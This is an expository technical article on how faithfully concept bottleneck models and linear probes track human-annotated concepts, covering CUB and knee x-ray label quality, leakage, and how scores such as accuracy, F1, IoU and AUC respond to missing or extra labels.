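# Faithfulness of concept bottleneck models and linear probes to annotated concepts

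## What concept bottleneck neurons and linear probes are

A neural network that recognises birds turns the pixels of a photograph into a species name through a long series of intermediate numbers, none of which has a labelled meaning. Researchers in concept-based interpretability look for numbers inside a network that represent concepts people have words for, such as "black wing", or build the network so that it contains them. Two common methods start from human labels. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has a neuron for each concept, trained to predict that concept. A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher fits to the intermediate numbers of a network that has already been trained. Both methods produce a unit for each concept that outputs a single number and is named after the concept, but the unit may not represent that concept faithfully.

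A network receives a photograph of a crow as a grid of pixel values, *x*. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. The backbone is the large body of the network, usually already trained on a big general collection of pictures. It outputs perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand activations, from which a small last layer predicts the species. A concept label is a human annotation of the same photograph, such as "black wing: present" or "yellow belly: absent". Much of the research uses the labels of Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes as a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species with 312 visual attributes.

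### The concept bottleneck model

Systems that predict attributes first and the answer second existed by 2009, for faces and for animals. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea for deep networks and gave these models the name they now carry. The model has the form

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

The function *g* takes the photograph and outputs *k* numbers, one per concept. The function *f* takes only those *k* numbers and outputs the species. On CUB, Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the attributes, used a standard image network, Inception-v3, for *g*, and made *f* a single linear layer. Converting an ordinary network only requires resizing one layer to exactly *k* neurons and adding a loss that penalises each neuron when its output differs from its concept label. For the crow, the "black wing" neuron outputs a raw score, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(t)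 = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts it to a probability, say 0.93.

Training needs photographs $x_i$ labeled with both concepts $c_i$ and species $y_i$. $L_Y$ is the loss on the species, and $L_C$ is the loss on a single concept. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes, which differ in the input *f* gets during training and in whether the species loss is used to train *g*.

Independent training fits the two halves separately, each on human labels:

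$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i), y_i\big).$$

Here *f* trains on clean zeros and ones, but at test time it receives the predictions of *g*, including its mistakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) lists this mismatch as a drawback of the scheme and the strongest alignment with human meaning as its advantage.

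Sequential training fits *g* in the same way and then fits *f* on what *g* actually outputs, which removes the mismatch:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x_i)), y_i\big).$$

Joint training fits both halves at once on a weighted sum:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big].$$

The weight λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes concept errors relative to species errors. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the result is an ordinary network. As λ grows without limit, the scheme becomes sequential training. At intermediate values, the species loss can make the "black wing" neuron a less accurate indicator of black wings wherever that helps predict the species.

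Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for CUB. Because the sum runs over 112 concepts, the concept terms together carry about the same weight as the species term. On their other task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays with ten concepts, they used λ = 1, and a weight of 0.01 produced concept predictions that aligned less well with the radiologists' labels. On CUB, the freedom of joint training improved species accuracy. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of test birds, compared with about 24% for each of the other two schemes and 17.5% for a standard network that ignored concepts.

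### The linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a network's activations without changing the network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. At each layer, they fitted a classifier of the form softmax(*Wh* + *b*) to the activations *h*, where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities and training the probe changes only *W* and *b*. Their probes predicted the network's own classes, but they noted that any other set of labels would work as well.

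For one yes-or-no concept the formula shrinks. Let *z* be the backbone's activations for the crow photograph. The probe computes

$$\hat{c} = \sigma(v \cdot z + b),$$

where *v* holds one weight per activation. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fit *v* and *b* by minimising the cross-entropy

$$-\frac{1}{|Z^+|}\sum_{z \in Z^+} \log \sigma(v\cdot z+b) \;-\; \frac{1}{|Z^-|}\sum_{z \in Z^-} \log\big(1-\sigma(v\cdot z+b)\big),$$

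with $Z^+$ the activations of images that show the concept and $Z^-$ those of images that do not. (For a graded concept, such as the severity of a bone spur, a linear regression does the same job.) Geometrically, *v* is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe checks how far an image lies along it. The usual name for such a direction is a concept activation vector.

A linear probe is easy to fit, perhaps too easy. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept, far fewer images than activations, and found that a probe could separate the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. A probe's quality can therefore be judged only on held-out images.

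### Where the two families overlap

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a bottleneck out of probes. They froze a backbone and fitted a linear support vector machine (another kind of linear classifier) for each concept, which gave a direction $v_i$. They then scored each image by its projection onto that direction,

$$s_i(x) = \frac{z \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2},$$

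and trained a sparse linear classifier to predict the species from the scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$ alone. The projection drops the probe's offset *b* and changes its scale, but a linear classifier on top can absorb both. So a post-hoc CBM is a set of linear probes with a final classifier that reads only their outputs. On CUB it reached 58.8% accuracy, where the original network had 61.2%. In a hybrid version Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a second predictor that reads the full activations and makes up for whatever the concepts miss. With that addition the bottleneck is no longer one: as *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) objects, such residual connections leave paths for information that concept supervision cannot shape.

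A CBM can also reduce to a set of linear probes. If everything in *g* except its last linear layer is frozen during training, *g* amounts to *k* logistic regressions on fixed activations, which are *k* linear probes. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) accordingly describes most CBM variants, including post-hoc ones, as a linear concept layer followed by a linear classifier, with differences in supervision and training. Two differences matter when comparing CBMs with probes. Training on concept labels changes the backbone itself in the CBMs of Koh and colleagues, whereas a probe uses activations produced by some other training. A CBM also computes its final answer from its bottleneck neurons, while the output of a standalone probe plays no part in the model's answer.

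Another recurring variant is the concept embedding model (CEM) of Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*. For each concept, it computes a vector $c^+$ for "present", a vector $c^-$ for "absent", and a probability $\hat{p}$ that the concept is present. It passes the mixture $\hat{p}\,c^+ + (1-\hat{p})\,c^-$ to the final classifier *f*. The probability is the unit named after the concept, but *f* takes the mixed vector as input, which can hold much more information. In the shared notation of Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, every CBM is a special case of a CEM in which the vector is a single number between 0 and 1.

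### What it can mean for a concept score to be right

Suppose the "black wing" unit gives 0.93 for the crow. Three different things could be in doubt:

- whether the unit agrees with the human labels, over many photographs;
- whether it responds to black wings, and not to something that tends to come with them, such as a black tail;
- whether the model uses it in arriving at "crow".

High agreement with annotations doesn't show that a probe detects the concept itself. For each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe and collected images without the concept that the probe wrongly accepted. They then trained a second probe with those false positives as its only positive examples. These second probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real concept, against 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two kinds of probe were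 also close, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Much of what a normal probe detects is therefore probably other things that tend to appear with the concept.

The word "faithful" turns up in answers to all of these doubts, and it has two main senses. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a formal version of the newer one. A concept projection $\pi_\theta$, meaning the map from activations to concept scores with adjustable weights θ, is faithful if its weights solve

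$$\arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[\, L(\pi_\theta(z(x)),\, c)\,\big].$$

This means that no other setting of the weights would give a lower expected loss against the true concepts *c* on photographs drawn from the task where the model is used. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had earlier used the word informally in much the same way, for concept representations that one can trust to match their labels.

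The definition ties faithfulness to a population of images, so a projection can be faithful on museum photographs and unfaithful on garden ones. It refers to the true concepts, which the annotations may not record correctly. It also compares a projection only with others of the same form. If the activations hold no linear trace of wing colour, the best linear projection is poor but still counts as faithful. Schmalwasser and colleagues add that a faithful projection recovers the expected value of the concept given the image, but this holds only when the projection is flexible enough to express that value. If black wings and black tails always went together in the task's photographs, a projection that detected tails would score as well as one that detected wings. Because the definition measures only agreement with the concept, it can distinguish the two projections only when some images show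 one feature without the other.

Species accuracy can't stand in for faithfulness to the annotated concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept directions in post-hoc CBMs with the same number of random, meaningless directions, and the models did about as well on a 100-class image task. Enough random projections preserve most of the information in the activations, and the final classifier can use that information.

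In its older sense, faithfulness is a property of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, surveyed how NLP researchers evaluated it and argued for treating it as a matter of degree, since no explanation may be able to meet a yes-or-no standard. The current definition, as given in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process. Plausibility, by contrast, is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers can't observe the reasoning process directly, so they test faithfulness through proxies, and the thesis describes validating those proxies as still an open problem.

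A unit can easily be faithful in one sense but not the other. A probe might match every "black wing" label on a network that ignores wing colour when it classifies birds. The probe would be faithful to the concept but would not explain why the network answered "crow". The newer sense is the relevant one for comparing bottleneck neurons with probes, because it concerns whether a unit agrees with the concept it is named after on the data where the unit is used. Whether the model relies on the unit is a separate question. A bottleneck model computes its prediction from its concept neurons, whereas a probe is added to a network that makes its predictions without it.

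### Why a probe may find what the model never uses

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the problem to the probe being trained after the network, without reference to the network's original task. The network's activations contain a lot of information about the input that the task doesn't require. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes some of it as "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later layers never read.

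A probe can detect a property that the network does not use. In their first experiment, Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for handwritten digits. The probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% through the network's random layers, although such a network cannot be using digit identity for anything. Training does not remove unused information either. In the synthetic language tasks of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered properties that the task did not need, with accuracy well above chance, even when the property varied as random noise.

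*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) suggests that the features a probe relies on can differ widely from those that affect a language model's answers. The study used a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and split the model's activations into many narrower features. The features with the most weight in the probe and those that most affected the model's answers overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%.

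### Why a bottleneck neuron may mean more than its name

In a CBM without side paths, the species prediction depends on the photograph only through the concept scores. Probes offer no such guarantee. Even in a CBM, the guarantee applies to the concept layer as a whole, not to each neuron. If the final classifier *f* gives the "black wing" neuron a weight near zero, that neuron has almost no effect on the prediction. Checking whether a neuron matters requires inspecting the weights of *f*, or changing the neuron's value and seeing whether the prediction changes.

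The larger worry is that the concept loss trains each neuron to carry all the information about its concept but does not stop it from carrying other information, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. In their notation, $Z_j$ is the neuron's value and $C_j$ is the concept. CBM training raises the mutual information $I(Z_j; C_j)$, which measures how much one reveals about the other. It does not limit $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, which measures how much the neuron still reveals about the photograph *X* once the concept is known. In the worst case, a neuron could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

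If the neuron gives 0.93 for crows and 0.97 for grackles, another black-winged bird, both scores round to "present" and agree with the label, but *f* can use the difference to tell the species apart. This is leakage, meaning that a concept score carries information beyond the concept itself that helps with the final answer. Joint training directly rewards leakage because the species loss is also used to train *g*. Sequential training doesn't train *g* on the species loss, but *f* can still learn to use differences in *g*'s scores. In independent training, *f* learns from zeros and ones, so it isn't trained to use the difference between 0.93 and 0.97.

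## How concepts are annotated and how reliable the labels are

Researchers can measure a unit's faithfulness only against labels, so the result is no more reliable than the labels. In CUB, crowd workers annotated the photographs, and researchers later processed their answers to produce the labels.

### The original bird labels

Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected photographs from Flickr, about 60 for most species. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to annotate them. The vocabulary, which came from an online tool for identifying birds, has 28 groups, such as bill shape and belly colour, each with several options (15 for belly colour). Counting every option as a separate yes-or-no attribute gives 312 in total.

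Five workers also clicked on 15 body parts in each photograph, such as the beak, nape and tail, and noted whether each part was visible. The dataset records the median position of each part. These positions, called part keypoints, later let researchers test where in a photograph a concept score comes from. Koh and colleagues note that each attribute label, by contrast, comes from a single worker with no expertise in birds, so no one can tell from the original data whether a second person would have given the same answer. Wah and colleagues warned that attributes and part locations are more open to error and subjectivity than species names.

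Each worker also recorded a certainty score. The four levels are "not visible", "guessing", "probably" and "definitely", as listed in *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, the dataset's loader in the PyTorch Concepts software library. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, point out that one score covers a whole group of attributes. A worker might be sure that a beak is not rounded but unsure whether to call it dagger-shaped or pointed, and a score of "probably" does not show which options the worker doubted. The word also has no fixed probability, and the PyTorch Concepts loader's default value of 0.75 is only a convention.

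Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some CUB photographs also appear in ImageNet, on which many backbones are trained. A backbone's training data may therefore include some of CUB's test images.

### From 312 attributes to 112 concepts

Koh and colleagues considered the attribute labels too noisy to use as they were. Some workers, for instance, might call a species' belly red while others call it rufous, a reddish brown. They processed the labels in two steps:

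1. For each species and each attribute, they took a majority vote over the photographs. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wing", every crow got that label, and otherwise no crow did.
2. They discarded every attribute that, after the vote, was present in fewer than 10 of the 200 species.

This left 112 concepts and replaced 11,788 sets of answers with 200, one for each species. A crow photographed from the front with its wings hidden is now labeled as having black wings, because most other crows are. Koh and colleagues say this approximation mostly holds, except where part of the bird is hidden from view or where a species looks different by sex or age.

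The second step removed ordinary attributes as well as odd or obscure ones, so the remaining 112 concepts leave out some of what people notice about these birds. In the list of kept concepts that PyTorch Concepts reproduces, wings can be brown, grey, yellow, black, white or buff. No body part can be red or green, although the 200 species include the cardinal, the vermilion flycatcher and the green jay. "Rufous belly" is also missing. When Collins and colleagues asked new annotators how likely each attribute was, the annotators gave substantial probability to attributes that the filter had removed.

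The processed labels remain the standard. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same 112 class-level concepts. It also tests on Animals with Attributes 2, a dataset of animal photographs whose 85 attributes are likewise the same for every image of a class.

### Labels from radiologists

The x-ray task of Koh and colleagues uses data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which follows people who have arthritis of the knee or are at high risk of it. The processed data contain 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each observation being one knee at one point in time. Radiologists graded each knee for overall severity and for 18 specific features. Koh and colleagues dropped the eight features that were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays and kept ten: four grades for bone spurs, four for sclerosis (hardening of the bone) and two for narrowing of the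 joint space.

These are instance-level labels, so two knees with the same overall grade can have different feature grades. The labels come from experts who use the same features to decide the overall grade. Two radiologists graded joint space narrowing, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements, but only one graded each of the other eight features.

The OAI study graded eight features only in participants who had reached a set level of arthritis in at least one knee at some point. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and entered zeros, so some of the labels are assumptions. The assumption is medically plausible, but it means a model can get these labels right by recognising a healthy knee, without checking for bone spurs. The same problem affects every concept in CUB.

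### How often the two sets of bird labels agree

CUB's original answers still exist, so anyone can compare them with the majority-vote labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* did so for the 112 concepts. Let $a_{ij}$ be the worker's answer for concept *j* in photograph *i*, and let $m_{ij}$ be the class-level label that the photograph gets from its species. If $K_t$ is the set of image and concept pairs with a certainty score of at least *t*, then

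$$\text{Agreement}(t) = \frac{1}{|K_t|} \sum_{(i,j)\in K_t} \mathbf{1}\big[a_{ij} = m_{ij}\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Over all pairs, the agreement is about 82%. Keeping only the answers marked "definitely" discards nearly half of the pairs and raises the agreement to only about 84%. Hesitant workers are therefore not the main cause of the mismatch.

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) found almost the same overall agreement, 82.5%, in *SUB*, which tests CBMs on synthetic bird images. When they looked at 17 of the concepts only in species whose class-level label is "present", the workers' answers matched the label just 57.5% of the time. That is close to the lowest value a majority vote allows, since the vote marks a concept as present only when more than half of the photographs have it. The overall agreement is much higher because most concepts are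 absent from most birds, and the two sets of labels usually agree on absences.

The audit gives three causes for the disagreement. One is that parts are often not visible in the photograph. A branch may cover the legs, or the resolution may be too low to show the pattern on a wing, but the class-level label still marks the concept as present. Agreement is lowest for attributes that are hard to see, such as details of shape and the tail, and higher for overall colour and size.

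The vote also erases variation within a species. If the females are brown, the males are black and most of the photographs show males, then a brown female gets the label "black". A photograph can also show a concept that the vote has removed from the species. In 64–65% of the disagreements, the worker marked the concept as present and the class-level label is "absent". These cases make up about 12 of every 100 pairs, compared with about 6 where the class-level label is "present" and the worker did not mark the concept.

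The third cause is worker error. In one photograph from the audit, only the bird's head is visible, but the worker also labeled attributes of the body and tail.

With one worker per image, variation between birds is hard to distinguish from variation between workers. If 40% of the workers call a species' brown back "buff", the vote sets "buff" to absent, and the disagreement looks the same as if 40% of the birds had buff backs. New annotations by Collins and colleagues suggest that differences between people matter. They asked 89 people to each give probabilities for all 28 attribute groups on two photographs. Answers for the same photograph varied widely, especially for wing shape and wing pattern. The annotators also tended to round high probabilities up to certainty, so "definitely" answers may be less reliable than they sound. However, trained models had misclassified about half of the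 photographs, so the results probably overstate how much people disagree about a typical CUB image.

### Looking up the concepts from the species

When labels are assigned per class, a model can predict the concepts from the species alone. Suppose a model recognises every species correctly and stores a table with one row for each of the 200 species and one column for each of the 112 concepts. For a crow, it outputs the crow's row. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* observes that such a model reaches 100% concept accuracy without using the wings or legs in the image. It could identify crows by their heads, or even by the background, and its "black wing" unit would still match every label.

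The shortcut works well even when the model makes mistakes about the species. Let *a* be the model's species accuracy, and let *d* be the average share of the 112 labels on which the wrongly chosen species differs from the right one. The concept accuracy of the lookup is then

$$1 - (1-a)\,d.$$

If species accuracy is 80% and confused species differ on a fifth of their labels, this gives 96%. Models tend to confuse birds that look alike and so share most of their labels, which keeps *d* small.

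A unit that detected the concept it is named after, and gave the same answer as the worker for every photograph, would score 82% against the class-level labels, because that is how often the workers' answers match them. To score higher, it would have to predict grey legs for a bird whose legs are hidden, or male plumage for a female. Such predictions need information from something other than the visible concept, and the species is the obvious source. The audit therefore treats concept accuracies far above 82%, such as the roughly 95% that CBMs reach on these labels, as a sign that the models predict what is typical of the species.

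The 82% limit assumes that the workers were right. A majority vote averages out individual mistakes, so a unit that detected black wings more reliably than a careless worker would agree with the vote more often than the worker did. In the audit, CBMs trained on the workers' own answers matched those answers on 80% of test pairs but matched the class-level labels on 84%. Training may have averaged out some of the workers' errors, but the models could also have picked up cues to the species.

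However, worker error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. At 95% concept accuracy, only 5 of the 18 percentage points of disagreement remain. If models reached that accuracy from visible evidence alone, worker error would have to account for most of the disagreement between the two sets of labels. Hidden parts and differences between males and females would account for very little, yet both are common in bird photographs. The exact split is unknown because CUB has no second worker's labels for each image. Some of the accuracy above 82% must then come from something other than the visible concept.

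### How much the labels reveal about the species

A CBM can name the species from its concepts alone only if the concepts contain enough information to identify it. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* tested how much information they contain by training classifiers to name the species from only the worker's 112 yes-or-no answers for an image. Class-level labels would have been useless for this test because each species has its own row of labels, so a classifier could look up which species the row belongs to.

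The best classifier, a small neural network with two layers of 256 units, reached 37.5% accuracy on test images, where random guessing would give 0.5%. Blanking out the answers marked "not visible" left the best score unchanged. With those answers blanked out, gradient-boosted decision trees reached 36.0% and a linear classifier 32.5%. Since three quite different methods scored similarly, the main limit is probably the information in the labels, not the choice of classifier. Keeping only the answers marked "definitely" made the results considerably worse, because it removed more useful information than noise.

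Many CBMs name the right species more than 70% of the time, about twice the audit's figure of 37.5%. The audit calls its figure the centre of a "reference band" rather than a ceiling, for two reasons. First, the workers' mistakes make the species harder to recover, so more careful labels for the same 112 concepts could support a higher accuracy. Second, yes-or-no labels discard detail in the photograph. Two species may both have a "yellow belly" even though one belly is pale and the other bright, and a model that outputs a graded score can use that real difference in belly colour to tell them apart.

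The classifiers also had only the 112 concepts that the filter kept. The discarded attributes, including every one for the color red, might have helped them separate more species. A CBM with 70% species accuracy may therefore be using real detail about the named concepts that the labels don't record, or species cues unrelated to those concepts.

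## Scoring a unit against concept labels, and what removing or adding labels does to the score

For a set of *n* photographs, a unit produces activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and annotators supply labels $c_1, \dots, c_n$, each 1 for "present" or 0 for "absent". A score reduces the two lists to one number. Researchers use many scores, and the same unit can do very well on one and poorly on another. The scores differ most for rare concepts, because a unit that never detects a rare concept still matches the label on nearly every photograph.

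### Scores for yes-or-no outputs

Accuracy and several related scores need a threshold that turns each activation into "on" or "off". For a bottleneck neuron, a probability of 0.5 is the obvious choice. For units without a natural threshold, researchers often count a fixed share of the photographs as "on", such as the 5% with the highest activations. Each photograph then falls into one of four groups:

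- true positives (TP), where the unit is on and the label is "present";
- false positives (FP), where the unit is on and the label is "absent";
- false negatives (FN), where the unit is off and the label is "present";
- true negatives (TN), where the unit is off and the label is "absent".

Five scores follow from these counts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{n}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

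$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

Precision is the share of "on" photographs that have the label, and recall is the share of labeled photographs on which the unit is on. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of photographs where the unit is on and the label is present, divided by the number where either is true. F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two scores rank units in the same order. Of the five scores, only accuracy uses true negatives.

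Precision and recall can show how a unit differs from its concept label. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) fitted probes that use only a few neurons of a language model in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. To them, high precision with low recall suggests that the neurons may represent something narrower than the concept, such as French nouns instead of French text. Low precision with high recall suggests either that the model represents something broader or that the neurons respond to several unrelated things. They used F1 as their main score because positive examples matter more to them than negative ones.

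### Scores for graded outputs

Other scores use the activations directly. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, also written AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph with the label activates the unit more than a randomly chosen one without it, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) comes from lowering the threshold step by step. If $P_i$ and $R_i$ are the precision and recall at step *i*, then

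$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i.$$

Pearson correlation measures how closely the activations and the labels rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2}},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are the averages of the two lists. It is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 when there is no linear relation.

Common advice holds that AUPRC is better than AUC for rare positives. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this as a general rule. Let *t* be the activation of a random positive photograph and FPR(*t*) the share of negative photographs with a higher activation. They prove that

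$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(c=0)\;\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(a>t)}\right].$$

The denominator $P(a>t)$ is small near the top of the ranking, so mistakes there lower the AUPRC more than mistakes further down. For example, if four photographs ordered from highest to lowest activation have the labels absent, present, absent, present, the AUC is 0.25 and the AUPRC is 0.5. Swapping either the top two photographs or the bottom two raises the AUC to 0.5, but the AUPRC rises to 0.75 for the top swap and only to 0.58 for the bottom one. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter for the intended use, not on how rare the concept is.

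### NeuronEval swaps precision and recall

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 scores in a framework called NeuronEval. They measure how well a proposed description of a unit predicts when the unit is on. Their formulas therefore treat the activation as the truth and the label as the prediction. This reverses the definitions above, so false positives swap with false negatives, and precision swaps with recall.

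NeuronEval uses "recall" for the share of activating images that carry the concept. Most evaluations of probes, including that of Gurnee and colleagues, call this precision. A later paper from the same group as NeuronEval, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), returns to the usual names and computes precision over the images that activate the unit.

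Swapping the roles of activation and label leaves accuracy, F1, IoU and correlation unchanged, but it changes AUC and AUPRC. NeuronEval uses the thresholded activation as the truth and the label as the score for "AUC" and "AUPRC", and lists the usual versions as "inverse AUC" and "inverse AUPRC". Below, all metric names have their usual meanings unless noted.

Studies with human raters often use precision because it doesn't require labels for the images on which the unit stays off, which are usually the great majority. A researcher shows raters the images with the highest activations and asks whether the description fits them. But raters who see only these images can't tell whether the concept also appears in images on which the unit stays off.

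### The missing labels test and the extra labels test

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a unit that activates for pets. The test set has six pictures, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The right description, "pet", gets a perfect value on every score. "Animal" also has a precision of 1, because every picture that activates the unit shows an animal, but its recall is only 0.5. "Dog" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.67. IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". Of precision, recall and IoU, only IoU is higher for "pet" than for both other descriptions.

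Their two tests do the same with random changes to the labels, which requires no knowledge of what the concepts mean:

- The missing labels test changes each "present" label to "absent" with probability one half.
- The extra labels test changes "absent" labels to "present" at random until there are, on average, twice as many "present" labels as before. With *m* positive labels among *n* images, each negative label flips with probability *m*/(*n* − *m*).

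If the original labels describe the unit well, both altered sets describe it worse, so a sound score must fall in both tests. Each test measures the percentage of units whose score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score passes if that percentage is above 90% in both tests, for real units and also for simulated units that match their labels perfectly.

The tests change only the labels used for scoring. The network, the unit and its activations stay the same. A result of 100% therefore means that the score fell for every unit, not that every unit was accurate. The tests don't show what happens when a CBM or a probe is trained on damaged labels.

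For thresholded scores, the effect on a perfect unit has a simple formula. Let γ be the share of images with the concept. Deleting a share *p* of the positive labels gives

$$\text{accuracy} = 1-p\gamma, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2-2p}{2-p}, \qquad \text{IoU} = 1-p,$$

and adding a share *p* of extra positive labels gives

$$\text{accuracy} = 1-p\gamma, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2}{2+p}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{1}{1+p}.$$

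The missing labels test uses *p* = ½ and the extra labels test uses *p* = 1. Only the accuracy formulas contain γ, so for a perfect unit only accuracy becomes less sensitive as the concept gets rarer.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 photographs include 50 with black wings, and the unit is on for exactly those 50. Accuracy, F1 and IoU are all 1. If half of the positive labels are deleted, the unit is still on for 50 photographs, but only 25 of them have the label, which gives TP = 25, FP = 25, FN = 0 and TN = 950. Accuracy is then 975/1,000 = 0.975, F1 is 50/75 = 0.667 and IoU is 25/50 = 0.5.

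If the labels are doubled instead, the unit is on for 50 of the 100 labeled photographs, so TP = 50, FP = 0, FN = 50 and TN = 900. Accuracy is 0.95, F1 is 0.667 and IoU is 0.5. In both cases half of the "present" labels are missing or wrong, but accuracy barely reflects this, staying at 0.95 or more.

Suppose a concept appears in 1 of 10,000 images, so a million images contain 100 positives. Deleting half of the positive labels changes 50 labels and lowers accuracy to 0.99995. Doubling the original 100 lowers it to 0.9999. Both drops are far below the 0.001 that the tests require, while F1 and IoU fall exactly as far as before. Accuracy barely changes because nearly all of it comes from images where the unit is off and the label is "absent", and both changes affect few of those images.

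The other scores follow from their definitions, for a unit that outputs 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise:

| Score | 50 in 1,000, half deleted | 50 in 1,000, doubled | 1 in 10,000, half deleted | 1 in 10,000, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| Precision | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
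| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUC | 0.987 | 0.75 | 0.99998 | 0.75 |
| AUPRC | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.5001 |
| Correlation | 0.698 | 0.688 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The AUC values also follow from a formula in Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. If a share α of the "present" labels and a share β of the "absent" labels are wrong, and the errors are random, then

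$$\text{AUC}_{\text{corrupted}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}.$$

Deleting 25 labels makes 25 of the 975 "absent" labels wrong, so β is about 0.026 and α is 0. Doubling the labels makes half of the "present" labels wrong, so α = 0.5 and β = 0. For a rare concept, deletions hardly change AUC because the wrong labels are a very small fraction of the "absent" labels, which keeps β close to zero.

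The formula also gives a reason to use AUC. Since α and β are the same for every unit scored against the same labels, random label errors shrink the differences in AUC between units but preserve their order. As Menon and colleagues show, a model that maximises AUC on the corrupted labels therefore maximises it on the clean ones too. A researcher who knows that labels are missing at random, and wants to find the unit that best follows the true concept, may prefer a score that the missing labels barely change.

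Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that scores that fail the missing labels test have an advantage when labels are incomplete. Some evaluations generate new pictures from a text prompt and count all other pictures as lacking the concept, although some of them contain it. These missing labels don't lower the scores that fail the test. But because these scores are insensitive to missing labels, they also can't be used to detect a description that is too narrow, so Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on them alone.

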